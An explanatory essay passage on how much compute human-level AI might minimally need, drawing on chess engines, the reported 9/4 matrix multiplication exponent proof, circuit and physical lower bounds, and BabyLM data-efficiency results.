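A chess program also doesn't have to see, keep its balance or store facts unrelated to chess. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses that dropping irrelevant processing, such as smell, would save only a factor of about two for a machine that does science. A machine that only plays chess can drop much more. For example, a chess-only network with just 9 million parameters had a rating of 2054 against other programs, well above the 1755 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no language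 model was known, as of April 2026, to have reached competition level by reasoning in words.

### Playing without search

A program can also do much of its work before the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind network with 270 million parameters that plays without looking ahead. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15 billion evaluations and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained the network to predict these evaluations. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best.

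On the website Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't have been playing from memory. It sometimes made aimless moves in won positions, so Stockfish could choose among its top five moves when all five looked at least 99% certain to win.

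Much of the search had moved into training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives the network's compute as about 427 billion FLOP per move, or 21 billion for each of roughly 20 legal moves. The network trained on 4×10^10 examples, and learning from an example takes about three times the compute of judging one. Training therefore took about 3×10^21 FLOP, enough to choose six billion moves, not counting Stockfish's 8,864 days.

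After all this training, the network still uses 427 billion FLOP per move, more than 100 times the number of cycles that Stockfish 8 needs to reach Kasparov's level. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow for computer tournaments.

Monroe and Chalmers reached slightly greater strength with 12.8 billion FLOP per move, partly by designing a network that can easily represent how pieces move. For a bishop, for example, distant squares on its diagonals matter more than the square beside it. Producing their training data also took a great deal of search. The data came from 500 million games that an earlier network played against itself, examining about 600 positions before each move. At roughly 200 moves per game, that is 6×10^13 position evaluations.

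The engines that dominate tournaments use both training and search. The network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions that a much larger network had scored. Training on that scale helps a small network evaluate positions well, and because the network is small, the program can run it many thousands of times per move.

### From chess to science

Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a well-designed system "very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess much better than any human, though people once thought the game used all of a person's intelligence. He thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He thought a system with a crow's intelligence might conceivably outdo human scientists if somebody designed it for science.

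To check the insect comparison, Byrnes compared a chess network with fewer than 50 million parameters to a honey bee's brain, which has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. This compares storage rather than compute. If a bee's synapses receive spikes as often as human ones, its brain passes 10^8 to 10^9 spikes per second. Stockfish 8 needs about 1.6×10^7 cycles per second to match Kasparov, so Christiano's claim holds for compute too. It would not hold for AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught system from 2017, which uses 1.8×10^9 FLOP to evaluate a single position. Even at one position per second, that would exceed the bee's spikes per second.

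The inference from chess to science is harder to defend. Chess has 64 squares and fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what position follows from any move, but a chemist can't try 86,000 experiments in three minutes. Evolution shaped the brain for seeing and moving but not for chess, so programs may save much less compute on vision and movement than on chess.

The figures for vision support this objection. An efficient classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten photographs per second, some 600 times what Stockfish 8 needs. If the primary visual cortex has one in 307 of the brain's neurons, its share of the spike count is between 3×10^10 and 3×10^12 per second. That is 3 to 300 times the classifier's figure, and the classifier does only part of that area's job. Even simple vision needs compute that chess doesn't, because a program has to process each pixel. A few operations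 on each of a million pixels, ten times a second, exceed the compute for Kasparov-level chess. A similar comparison is difficult for movement, which has no equivalent of an Elo rating.

But Byrnes notes that evolution barely selected people for programming or inventing technology either. In that respect, these skills resemble chess more than vision. Mathematics and programming also share some of the features that let machines play chess well with little compute. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so developers can try many approaches and keep those that work, much as Stockfish's developers test each change over thousands of games.

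By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. This shows that machines can do some of the work Christiano had in mind, but not that they can do it with no more compute than a crow's brain uses. The systems are large, general networks, and their developers seldom publish the compute used for a particular proof or program. Even when that amount is known, it might be no closer to the minimum needed for the task than Deep Blue's compute was in 1997.

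## Matrix multiplication and whether human-level performance has a minimum cost

Later chess programs showed that Deep Blue used far more compute than its task required, but no number of games can show what the minimum is. Finding the minimum compute for a task requires a proof that no program could do it with less, including programs nobody has thought of yet.

For simple tasks, the proof of a minimum can be short. Suppose a program has to find the largest of 64 different numbers by comparing them two at a time. It must rule out the other 63, and it can rule out a number only by comparing it with a larger one. Each comparison rules out at most one number, so the program needs at least 63 comparisons. Comparing each number in turn with the largest so far takes exactly 63, so that is the minimum.

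For most tasks, the most efficient known method uses far more compute than the best proven lower bound. Matrix multiplication had such a gap for more than fifty years, until the autumn of 2026, when an AI system found how fast the number of operations must grow with the size of the matrices.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a table of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their compute multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method finds each entry in the product by multiplying the numbers in one row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in one column of the second, then adding the results. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices this way takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the product. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n^3 multiplications.

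In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2-by-2 case with seven multiplications. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second have rows (e, f) and (g, h). The last column below shows an example where the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
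| p2 | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p3 | a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p4 | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p5 | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p6 | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| p7 | (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

The top row of the answer is p1 + p4 − p5 + p7 = 19 and p3 + p5 = 22. The bottom row is p2 + p4 = 43 and p1 − p2 + p3 + p6 = 50. The schoolbook method gives the same four numbers.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four, so it isn't worth using on single numbers. But the letters can also stand for matrices, so a program can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat each block as one letter. Saving a multiplication is then worth the extra additions, because multiplying two large blocks takes much more work than adding them. The program can repeat this for each of the seven block multiplications, and so on down to single numbers. For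 two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten rounds of this take 7^10, or 282 million, multiplications, compared with 8^10, or 1.07 billion, for the schoolbook method. For n-by-n matrices, Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 operations.

Mathematicians then looked for the lowest exponent that any method could approach. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that they had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent cannot be below 2, because any method must produce n^2 entries. They had made little progress in proving a stronger lower limit. One of the best results, by Markus Bläser, showed that a method needs about 2.5n^2 multiplications, which still allows an exponent of 2.

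Many researchers expected the answer to be 2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in that answer. He writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he doubted them only because he had seen no strong argument either way.

### An exponent of exactly 9/4

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an unreleased AI model that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that fast enough methods exist but did not construct one. Within the month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave formulas of Strassen's kind with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gave an explicit method.

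Three other mathematicians, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, showed that this type of argument could never get below 9/4. That left open whether a completely different approach could. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that none can. Maier outlines how it works:

1. Suppose that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. That algorithm would make it possible to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether the words in a list are all different. The shrinking could be repeated many times.
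3. A separate proof shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size.
4. Enough repetitions would take them below that size, so the algorithm cannot exist.

The proof therefore covers every algorithm, including unknown ones, because any algorithm that is too fast would lead to an impossible result. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, confirms that the exponent is 9/4.

An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as the matrices get larger, so it doesn't by itself determine how many operations a particular size requires. For example, a method that takes 10^12 × n^2.25 operations has a lower exponent than the schoolbook method, which takes about n^3, but it needs fewer operations only when n is above 10^16. A matrix that large would have more than 10^32 entries, too many for any computer to store.

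OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound for each fixed matrix size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The Lean proof does not cover this bound.

| Size | Lower bound | Strassen | Schoolbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 by 4 | 12 | 49 | 64 |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 3 million | 282 million | 1.07 billion |

Winograd proved in 1971 that seven is the minimum number of multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices, so the general lower bound of three is correct but weak. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for 4-by-4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, Strassen's method uses about 95 times as many multiplications as the lower bound, and one cannot tell from the exponent how much of that difference a better method could remove.

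The theorem applies to programs that multiply any two matrices exactly, so it does not set a minimum for the tasks neural networks perform either. A program that recognises faces might work with approximate products, with matrices that are mostly zeros, or without matrices at all.

### Assumed minimums that were wrong

The Fourier transform takes N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how strong each frequency is. The obvious method takes about N^2 operations. In 1965 Cooley and Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N, and for decades nobody improved on it by more than a constant factor.

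Earlier proofs that N log N was the minimum all applied only to restricted kinds of programs. For example, Morgenstern's 1973 proof assumes that a program never multiplies by a constant larger than one (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). On the same day as the matrix result, OpenAI proved that without such restrictions the minimum is about N times the square root of log N. The proof covers programs made entirely of weighted sums of two numbers, which include the fast Fourier transform.

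With a million samples, log N is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so a perfect method could save a factor of four or five at most. Its constant factors might cancel even that saving. Maier expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep the old method, partly because moving data takes most of their time.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers has a similar history. People had widely believed that n log n was optimal, but in October OpenAI claimed a slightly faster method. David Harvey, a mathematician who works on the problem, examined the claim in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) and found it plausible. He remarked that most of OpenAI's other surprising results had at least been expected to be true.

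Another example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Many results in computer science rested on the assumption that solving time multiplies by some fixed factor with each added variable. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that assumption with an algorithm whose solving time grows more slowly.

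Many specialists underestimated the compute needed for matrix multiplication and overestimated it for the other three tasks. All four tasks have precise definitions, and specialists had studied them for decades. There is much less basis for a guess about the minimum compute needed to write software or do science.

### Why nobody can prove a minimum for human-level performance

Matrix multiplication has a one-line definition that can be used in a proof to determine whether an output is right. Carlsmith's example of reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week has no such definition. Two good reviewers can write different reports, and nobody can list all the reports that would count as good enough, so nobody can prove that a program that uses little compute fails at the task.

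Replacing the vague task with an exact one, such as passing a particular exam, would make the minimum compute depend on the exam. If the questions were fixed in advance, a program could store the answers. Otherwise, a proof of the minimum would need an exact rule for marking any answer to any question.

In 1949, Claude Shannon proved by counting functions and circuits that most functions take a lot of computation. For example, 20 yes-or-no inputs have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A function with one yes-or-no output can assign either answer to each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Suppose we try to compute them with circuits of 30,000 gates, each of which combines two signals. Specifying a gate means choosing one of 16 types and two of about 30,000 signals, which takes about 33.75 bits. Specifying all 30,000 gates therefore takes fewer than 1,013,000 bits,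 so there are fewer than 2^1,013,000 such circuits. Each circuit computes only one function, so nearly every function needs a larger circuit.

By the same argument, nearly every function of a million black-or-white pixels needs more than 10^300,000 gates. A brain can't compute functions like that, so whatever people do with images belongs to the tiny minority of functions that need fewer gates. The counting argument does not identify which functions are in that minority or how many gates any of them needs.

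For specific problems whose answers are easy to check, the best lower bound before November 2026 was only a little over three gates per input. OpenAI's matrix paper improved on this, apparently without the company noticing. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, saw that part of the proof implies a stronger bound for circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. In these circuits, the number of gates has to grow faster than the number of input bits.

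*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from Go Check Yourself, a website that rechecks computer proofs, turned this into a formal result about ordinary circuits. According to the audit, a list of 2^w words with 2w bits each needs more than (w^η − 3)/4 gates per input bit once w is large enough. The exponent η is above zero, but the proof doesn't give its value. If η were 0.01, the formula would be positive only once words reached about 10^48 bits. The result is a breakthrough in circuit theory, but it gives no usable figure for any list that could be written down.

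Another advance that month concerned the permanent, a number calculated from the entries of an n-by-n matrix. The best known method takes about 2^n operations. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that, for circuits of additions and multiplications, the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's bound is stronger and includes an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the bound for a 100-by-100 matrix is about 2,000 operations, while the best known method takes about 10^30.

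A task may also have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some functions, given any program that takes t steps, there is another that takes about log t steps on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the second program, so the speedups never end. Blum constructed these functions to prove the theorem, and nobody has found a practical task that behaves this way. The theorem also requires infinitely many inputs. A person faces only finitely many situations in a lifetime, so some program must handle them with the fewest operations, although nobody knows how to find it.

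### Input and memory limits on a 1982 processor

Some weaker limits can be set without fully defining the task, because a machine has to take in information, store what it knows and fetch that knowledge while it works. A claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, shows how much these limits can rule out.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes his view that a superintelligence could probably get a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, to think as well and as fast as a person, perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

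One objection is that a program has to examine every pixel in an image if any pixel could change the right response. Examining a million pixels per image, at ten images per second and three operations per pixel, takes 3×10^7 operations per second. Intel's fastest 286 ran at 12.5 million cycles per second, so it could not keep up even if it finished an operation in every cycle.

But this limit applies only to a machine that has to see in that much detail. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, at the same speed, takes 3×10^5 operations per second, which a 286 could manage. A machine that did science by reading text would take in even less, since people read roughly 25 characters per second. A home computer from 1995, running at about 100 MHz, could read every pixel of the full million-pixel image, though with little time left for anything else.

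Byrnes's other objection is that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, while his limit for what an adult brain stores is 10 gigabytes, or 600 times as much. He supposes that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities or insects, and that this would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about as much, and that this rate seems high if anything. His later limit of 100 gigabytes is 6,000 times what a 286 can address.

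Both figures are upper bounds on what a person stores, but refuting Yudkowsky requires a lower bound on what a machine needs. Much of what people remember is irrelevant to their work, and a program can sometimes work out a fact instead of storing it. Byrnes's own case against the 286 is a hunch that 16 megabytes is too little for such a complicated world and that the processor is too slow to recalculate what doesn't fit. By his estimate, 9,000 books would compress to about 3 gigabytes, so 16 megabytes would hold around 50 books, with no room for the program. It is hard to believe that a machine could match a scientist with so little memory, but nobody has proved that it couldn't. The objection applies nearly as well to home computers of 1995, which typically came with 8 or 16 megabytes.

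A disk could hold the rest, but the machine would have to move the data to the processor. Reading 10 gigabytes takes nearly three hours at a megabyte per second, which was fast for a disk in the 1980s. A 286 could fetch at most about 12 megabytes per second even from its main memory. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the 286 could fetch at most about 4 megabytes per thought, or 0.04% of 10 gigabytes.

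Nobody knows what share of their knowledge people use in one thought. Byrnes thinks the share is small because people need reminding. Someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing, and then the likeness is obvious. A brain that searched everything it knew several times a second would have noticed the likeness at once. If the share is small enough, and a machine can find the right part of its memory without searching the rest, moving data from memory adds little to the resources the machine needs.

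### Lookup tables

A program can avoid nearly all arithmetic if it has enough memory. For example, it can store the product of every pair of four-digit numbers in advance, using the two numbers as the address. It can then find any of these products with one fetch from memory instead of a multiplication. A proof of a lower bound on FLOP therefore has to limit memory as well.

| Task | Entries in the table | Approximate size |
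|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | 65,536 | 131 kilobytes |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 10^8 | 400 megabytes |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 2×10^19 | 1.5×10^20 bytes |
| Reply to any message of 100 characters | 5×10^147 | 10^150 bytes |

The last row assumes an alphabet of 30 symbols and replies of a few hundred characters. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could build this lookup table. But a program that used it would converse as well as whoever wrote the entries, and it would do no floating-point arithmetic.

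Carlsmith assumes that memory is never the bottleneck, but he rules out unrealistically extreme amounts of it, which excludes programs that look up every answer in a giant table. This is reasonable for his purpose, though it means that the minimum compute depends on how much memory counts as unrealistic. In chess, tables of about 18 terabytes already give the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so a program can play those endings without searching ahead. Computing the entries beforehand took a great deal of work, and a table for conversation would need somebody to work out every reply.

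### The energy limit on erasing information

Physics also limits how many bits the brain can erase per second. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this comes to 3×10^−21 joules. The brain uses about 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second.

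Turning this into a figure for machines requires assuming that a machine needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, in which case 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to be higher than this kind of limit suggests, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. One gap is that Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 loses none, since repeating the step restores the original, so operations like this have no minimum energy and a brain could in principle do any number of them.

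Some people have also used the limit to argue that the brain must do an enormous amount of computation. In a discussion on Metaculus, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote that he would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of the limit. Byrnes responds by citing Carlsmith's report, which says that a typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. If the brain were near the limit, each spike would have to do work that required erasing billions of bits. Byrnes finds this very hard to believe, and points out that much of the energy goes into carrying a spike along an axon, which moves a bit without erasing anything.

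Whatever the brain's efficiency, the calculation gives no minimum for machines, because Landauer's principle does not determine how many erasures a task requires. The calculation can only find the most erasures a given power supply could support, or the least power a given rate of erasure requires. For example, a machine that erases 10^15 bits per second at body temperature needs at least 3 millionths of a watt.

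### Whether evolution found the most efficient method

Christiano expects the brain to be nearly optimal at the tasks that use most of its resources, which would give a lower bound on the compute they require without a mathematical proof. If he is right and those tasks are seeing and moving, a machine that could do everything a person does would need nearly as much computation as the whole brain. A machine that did only science or programming might need much less, unless those tasks depend on the same machinery.

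Hundreds of millions of years of selection are a good reason to expect the brain to handle vision and movement efficiently. But selection favoured animals that used little energy and reacted quickly, and it worked with cells that take about a millisecond to fire. The best method for such cells can still be wasteful on a chip. Byrnes usually finds the brain's design better than the alternatives people propose, so he doubts that a cleverer design would save orders of magnitude of compute, though he thinks the brain's algorithm might suit silicon much better or much worse than it suits neurons.

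To test the idea, researchers could choose a task that evolution has shaped for a long time, match an animal's performance on all of it, and then reduce the program's compute as far as possible. Fruit flies would be a good subject, because everything a fly does is more manageable to match than human vision. A fly's brain has about 50 million synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, together they receive 5×10^6 to 5×10^7 per second. A program that flew, landed, fed and escaped from predators as well as a fly, using a hundredth as many operations per second, would be strong evidence that evolution had not come close to the minimum, at least for flies.

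Image classifiers already use less compute than the visual cortex's share of the spike count, but they do only part of its work, so they don't settle the question. Christiano's view would look much stronger if programs that did all of the work needed less and less compute until they levelled off near the brain's figure, and if several unrelated designs levelled off at the same place. That still wouldn't be proof, because progress can resume after a long plateau. The best exponent for matrix multiplication fell only from 2.376 to 2.371 between 1990 and 2024, but two years later it was 2.25.

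## Learning a language from a childhood of speech or from trillions of words

A program could match a fly's flight with far fewer operations and still have taken more compute to train than the fly ever used. Training compute is the compute used per example multiplied by the number of examples. The number of examples needed depends on the learner's *sample efficiency*, which is how much it learns from a given amount of data. If a machine uses a hundredth as much compute as a brain on each example but needs 10,000 times as many examples, it uses 100 times as much compute in total.

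Language suits this comparison because researchers can count both the words children hear and the words in a model's training text. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds on this count for people and figures for several models. Models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

| Learner | Language input |
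|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6×10^6 words |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 6×10^7 words |
| Twenty-year-old who has also read a lot | 4×10^8 words |
| GPT-3 | 5×10^11 tokens |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 | 10^12 tokens |
| A company's model, according to a leak | 3.6×10^12 tokens |

Frank's upper bound for speech is about a million words a month, but recordings suggest that an average child hears around half that. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* reports a mean of 16,846 adult words a day for 227 six-month-olds, ranging from about 3,000 to 40,000. *Growing Up in a Digital World* found nearly the same mean, 17,267, in 84 two-year-olds.

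Many current systems train on trillions of words (Wilcox, 2025). Frank estimates that language models receive up to five orders of magnitude more words than children do, and at least three orders of magnitude more than even the most literate adults.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

When a language model reads a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Training also involves working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, a widely used rule. A token counts again each time the model rereads it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) gives the example of a model with 1.5 billion parameters that goes through a billion tokens 20 times, which takes 6 × 1.5×10^9 × 2×10^10, or 1.8×10^20 FLOP.

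Leading developers seldom publish the sizes of their newest models, but Min also considers a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, which is a reasonable stand-in for them. One pass through that text takes 4.2×10^24 FLOP. If the same model read only the 6×10^7 words that a child in a talkative family hears by age five, and each word were one token, training would take 2.5×10^19 FLOP. The first figure is about 170,000 times larger only because the model reads more text.

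At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the child's brain performs about 2.6×10^15 FLOP for every word the child hears, though this includes the computation for seeing, moving and sleeping. The model uses 4.2×10^11 FLOP per token, about 6,000 times less. But the model reads 170,000 times as many words, so its training takes nearly 30 times as many operations as the child's brain performs in five years.

This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the model's training takes nearly 3,000 times as much compute as the child's first five years. At the high end, 10^17 FLOP/s, the child's brain uses about four times as much compute as the model's training.

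### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has invited researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) put that number at under 100 million in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller track allows 10 million. More than half of the text the organisers supply is speech to children and children's stories, and the rest is film subtitles, conversations and Simple English Wikipedia. Entrants may substitute other text within the word limit.

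*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, which received 32 models. For the first time, the rules also limited how many times a model could train on the same text. The main track allowed ten passes, or a billion words in total. In 2024, models that made more passes had done better, which favoured teams with more computers. The organisers also thought it implausible that a child hears every sentence dozens or hundreds of times.

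One test presents a model with pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar and checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Others test reading comprehension, everyday knowledge, and whether a model can track objects as someone moves them between boxes. The table gives average scores on these tests, out of 100. The baselines are models that the organisers trained for comparison.

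| Track | Winning or best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text with images | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Interaction with a larger model | 54.4 | 54.1 |

No entry in the main track beat the baseline, GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. It learns to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage. The winning entry for 2025 was a diffusion model, which also learns by restoring hidden words. In the smaller track, the winning entry chose which words to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict. Many teams presented easy text before hard text, but changes to the model's design or its training task worked better.

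The organisers also scored how closely the models resembled people, for example by testing whether people took longer to read words to which the model gave a low probability. The winner in the smaller track, a model that divides its work among specialised subnetworks, scored 31.5 on this scale, while the best baseline scored 19.8.

Some entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar test, but they fell well short of people on the comprehension tests and did little better than guessing on everyday knowledge. The organisers had also hoped to test the models by giving them instructions, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably pick up a task that way. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more language than a child needs to hear before being able to learn the rules of a new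 board game.

These models train on about as many words as a child hears, but with much less compute than a child's brain uses. The main version of GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which took about 1.2×10^18 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does that much in 20 minutes. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the call for papers for the 2026 round, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that they don't limit compute, partly because the entries probably use no more than a child has. Extra compute is not enough by itself, since the text-only models that used more of it in 2025 did not score noticeably higher.

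### Paying for missing data with compute

Developers now have a commercial reason to get more from each word. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used to train language models quadruples. They asked how well a model could do if trained on only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute.

Using a bigger model and making it reread the text helps up to a point, but then the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept doing better, even with 140 times as many parameters as the standard recipe recommends for that much text.

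They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different things from the same text, so together they predict better than one large model.

The researchers measured the benefit as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the ordinary method would need to predict new text equally well. An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 3.75. The researchers estimated a limit of 5.17 by extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size. In a separate experiment, they took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble that reread 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than a single model given the full 73 billion.

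*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) went further with less text, training a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and making up to 960 passes over them. The researchers saved copies of the model at regular intervals and trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. A weighted average of the copies reached a data efficiency of 12.9 relative to nanochat, a simple training program. By the rule above, this training takes about 10^21 FLOP. A single pass over 12.9 times as much text, with a model of the same size, would take about 1.4×10^19 FLOP. On that comparison, reducing the text by a factor of 13 takes about 75 times as much compute.

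Data efficiency was already about 12 at 256 passes, and using nearly four times the compute raised it very little.

Ensembles also take more compute to run, because every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues cut this compute to an eighth by training one small model on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

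Another way to use compute is to have a model rewrite the text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rephrase each web page 32 times. The resulting model was 1.48 times as data-efficient as a well-tuned one that only reread the originals. Inserting generated explanations between parts of each page raised this to 1.80. However, Llama had learned from far more text than the small model was allowed, so some of its knowledge may have passed to the small model. The researchers expect the method to work without help from such a model, given enough compute, but they haven't shown this at the scale they tested. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports a gain from synthetic text of about four percentage points over plain rereading.

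Rereading can make training very slow. Min got the best results by adjusting the model after each small batch of text, but each adjustment has to wait for the previous one, so adding more chips doesn't speed up training much. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model rereading 10 trillion tokens this way could need more than 20 years to get near its best performance.

These data-efficiency figures use different baselines, so they shouldn't be multiplied. The largest is a factor of about 13, while the gap between models and people is a factor of at least 1,000. The experiments used small amounts of text and mostly measured how well a model predicts web pages. Kim and colleagues' 2025 calculations suggest that the gains would persist with more text, but nobody has published a test with trillions of tokens.

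### Why children need fewer words

Children may get better data than language models do. Adults speak to them in short sentences about things in view, and respond to what they say. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) tested part of this idea by training models on such speech, and found that it wasn't uniquely valuable. The researchers concluded that children's advantage comes from more efficient learning rather than better words. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared child-directed speech with Wikipedia text in English, French and German, with mixed results.

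A transcript leaves out most of what a child experiences, though. Professor Rowland emphasises in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children explore with their hands and mouths and seek out things to learn from. Some evidence suggests that such input helps. Scientific American describes a model that learned from 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, with transcripts of nearby speech. It learned to match many words to pictures nearly as accurately as models trained on far more language, though this skill is a small part of knowing a language.

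The BabyLM results are less encouraging, as no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025, and no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones. These were weak tests of the idea, because captioned photographs and a large model grading stories are poor substitutes for a child's surroundings and parents. Children born blind learn to talk, so vision can't be essential, although they still have touch, hearing and company.

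Children don't seem short of data if sensory input is counted. Moravec's calculation uses a million fibres and ten images a second. At that rate, one eye sends about 8×10^14 values during a child's waking hours over five years, which is 80 times the 10 trillion tokens in Min's example. Much of this input is repetitive, and nobody knows how much it contributes to language, but counting only words may greatly exaggerate children's sample efficiency.

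Another explanation is that evolution gives children a head start. Some researchers think infants are born with basic ideas about objects, events and other people. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that humans are "intelligent from the start", whereas AI starts knowing nothing. On this view, a childhood of speech is only the last stage of a much longer learning process that includes evolution.

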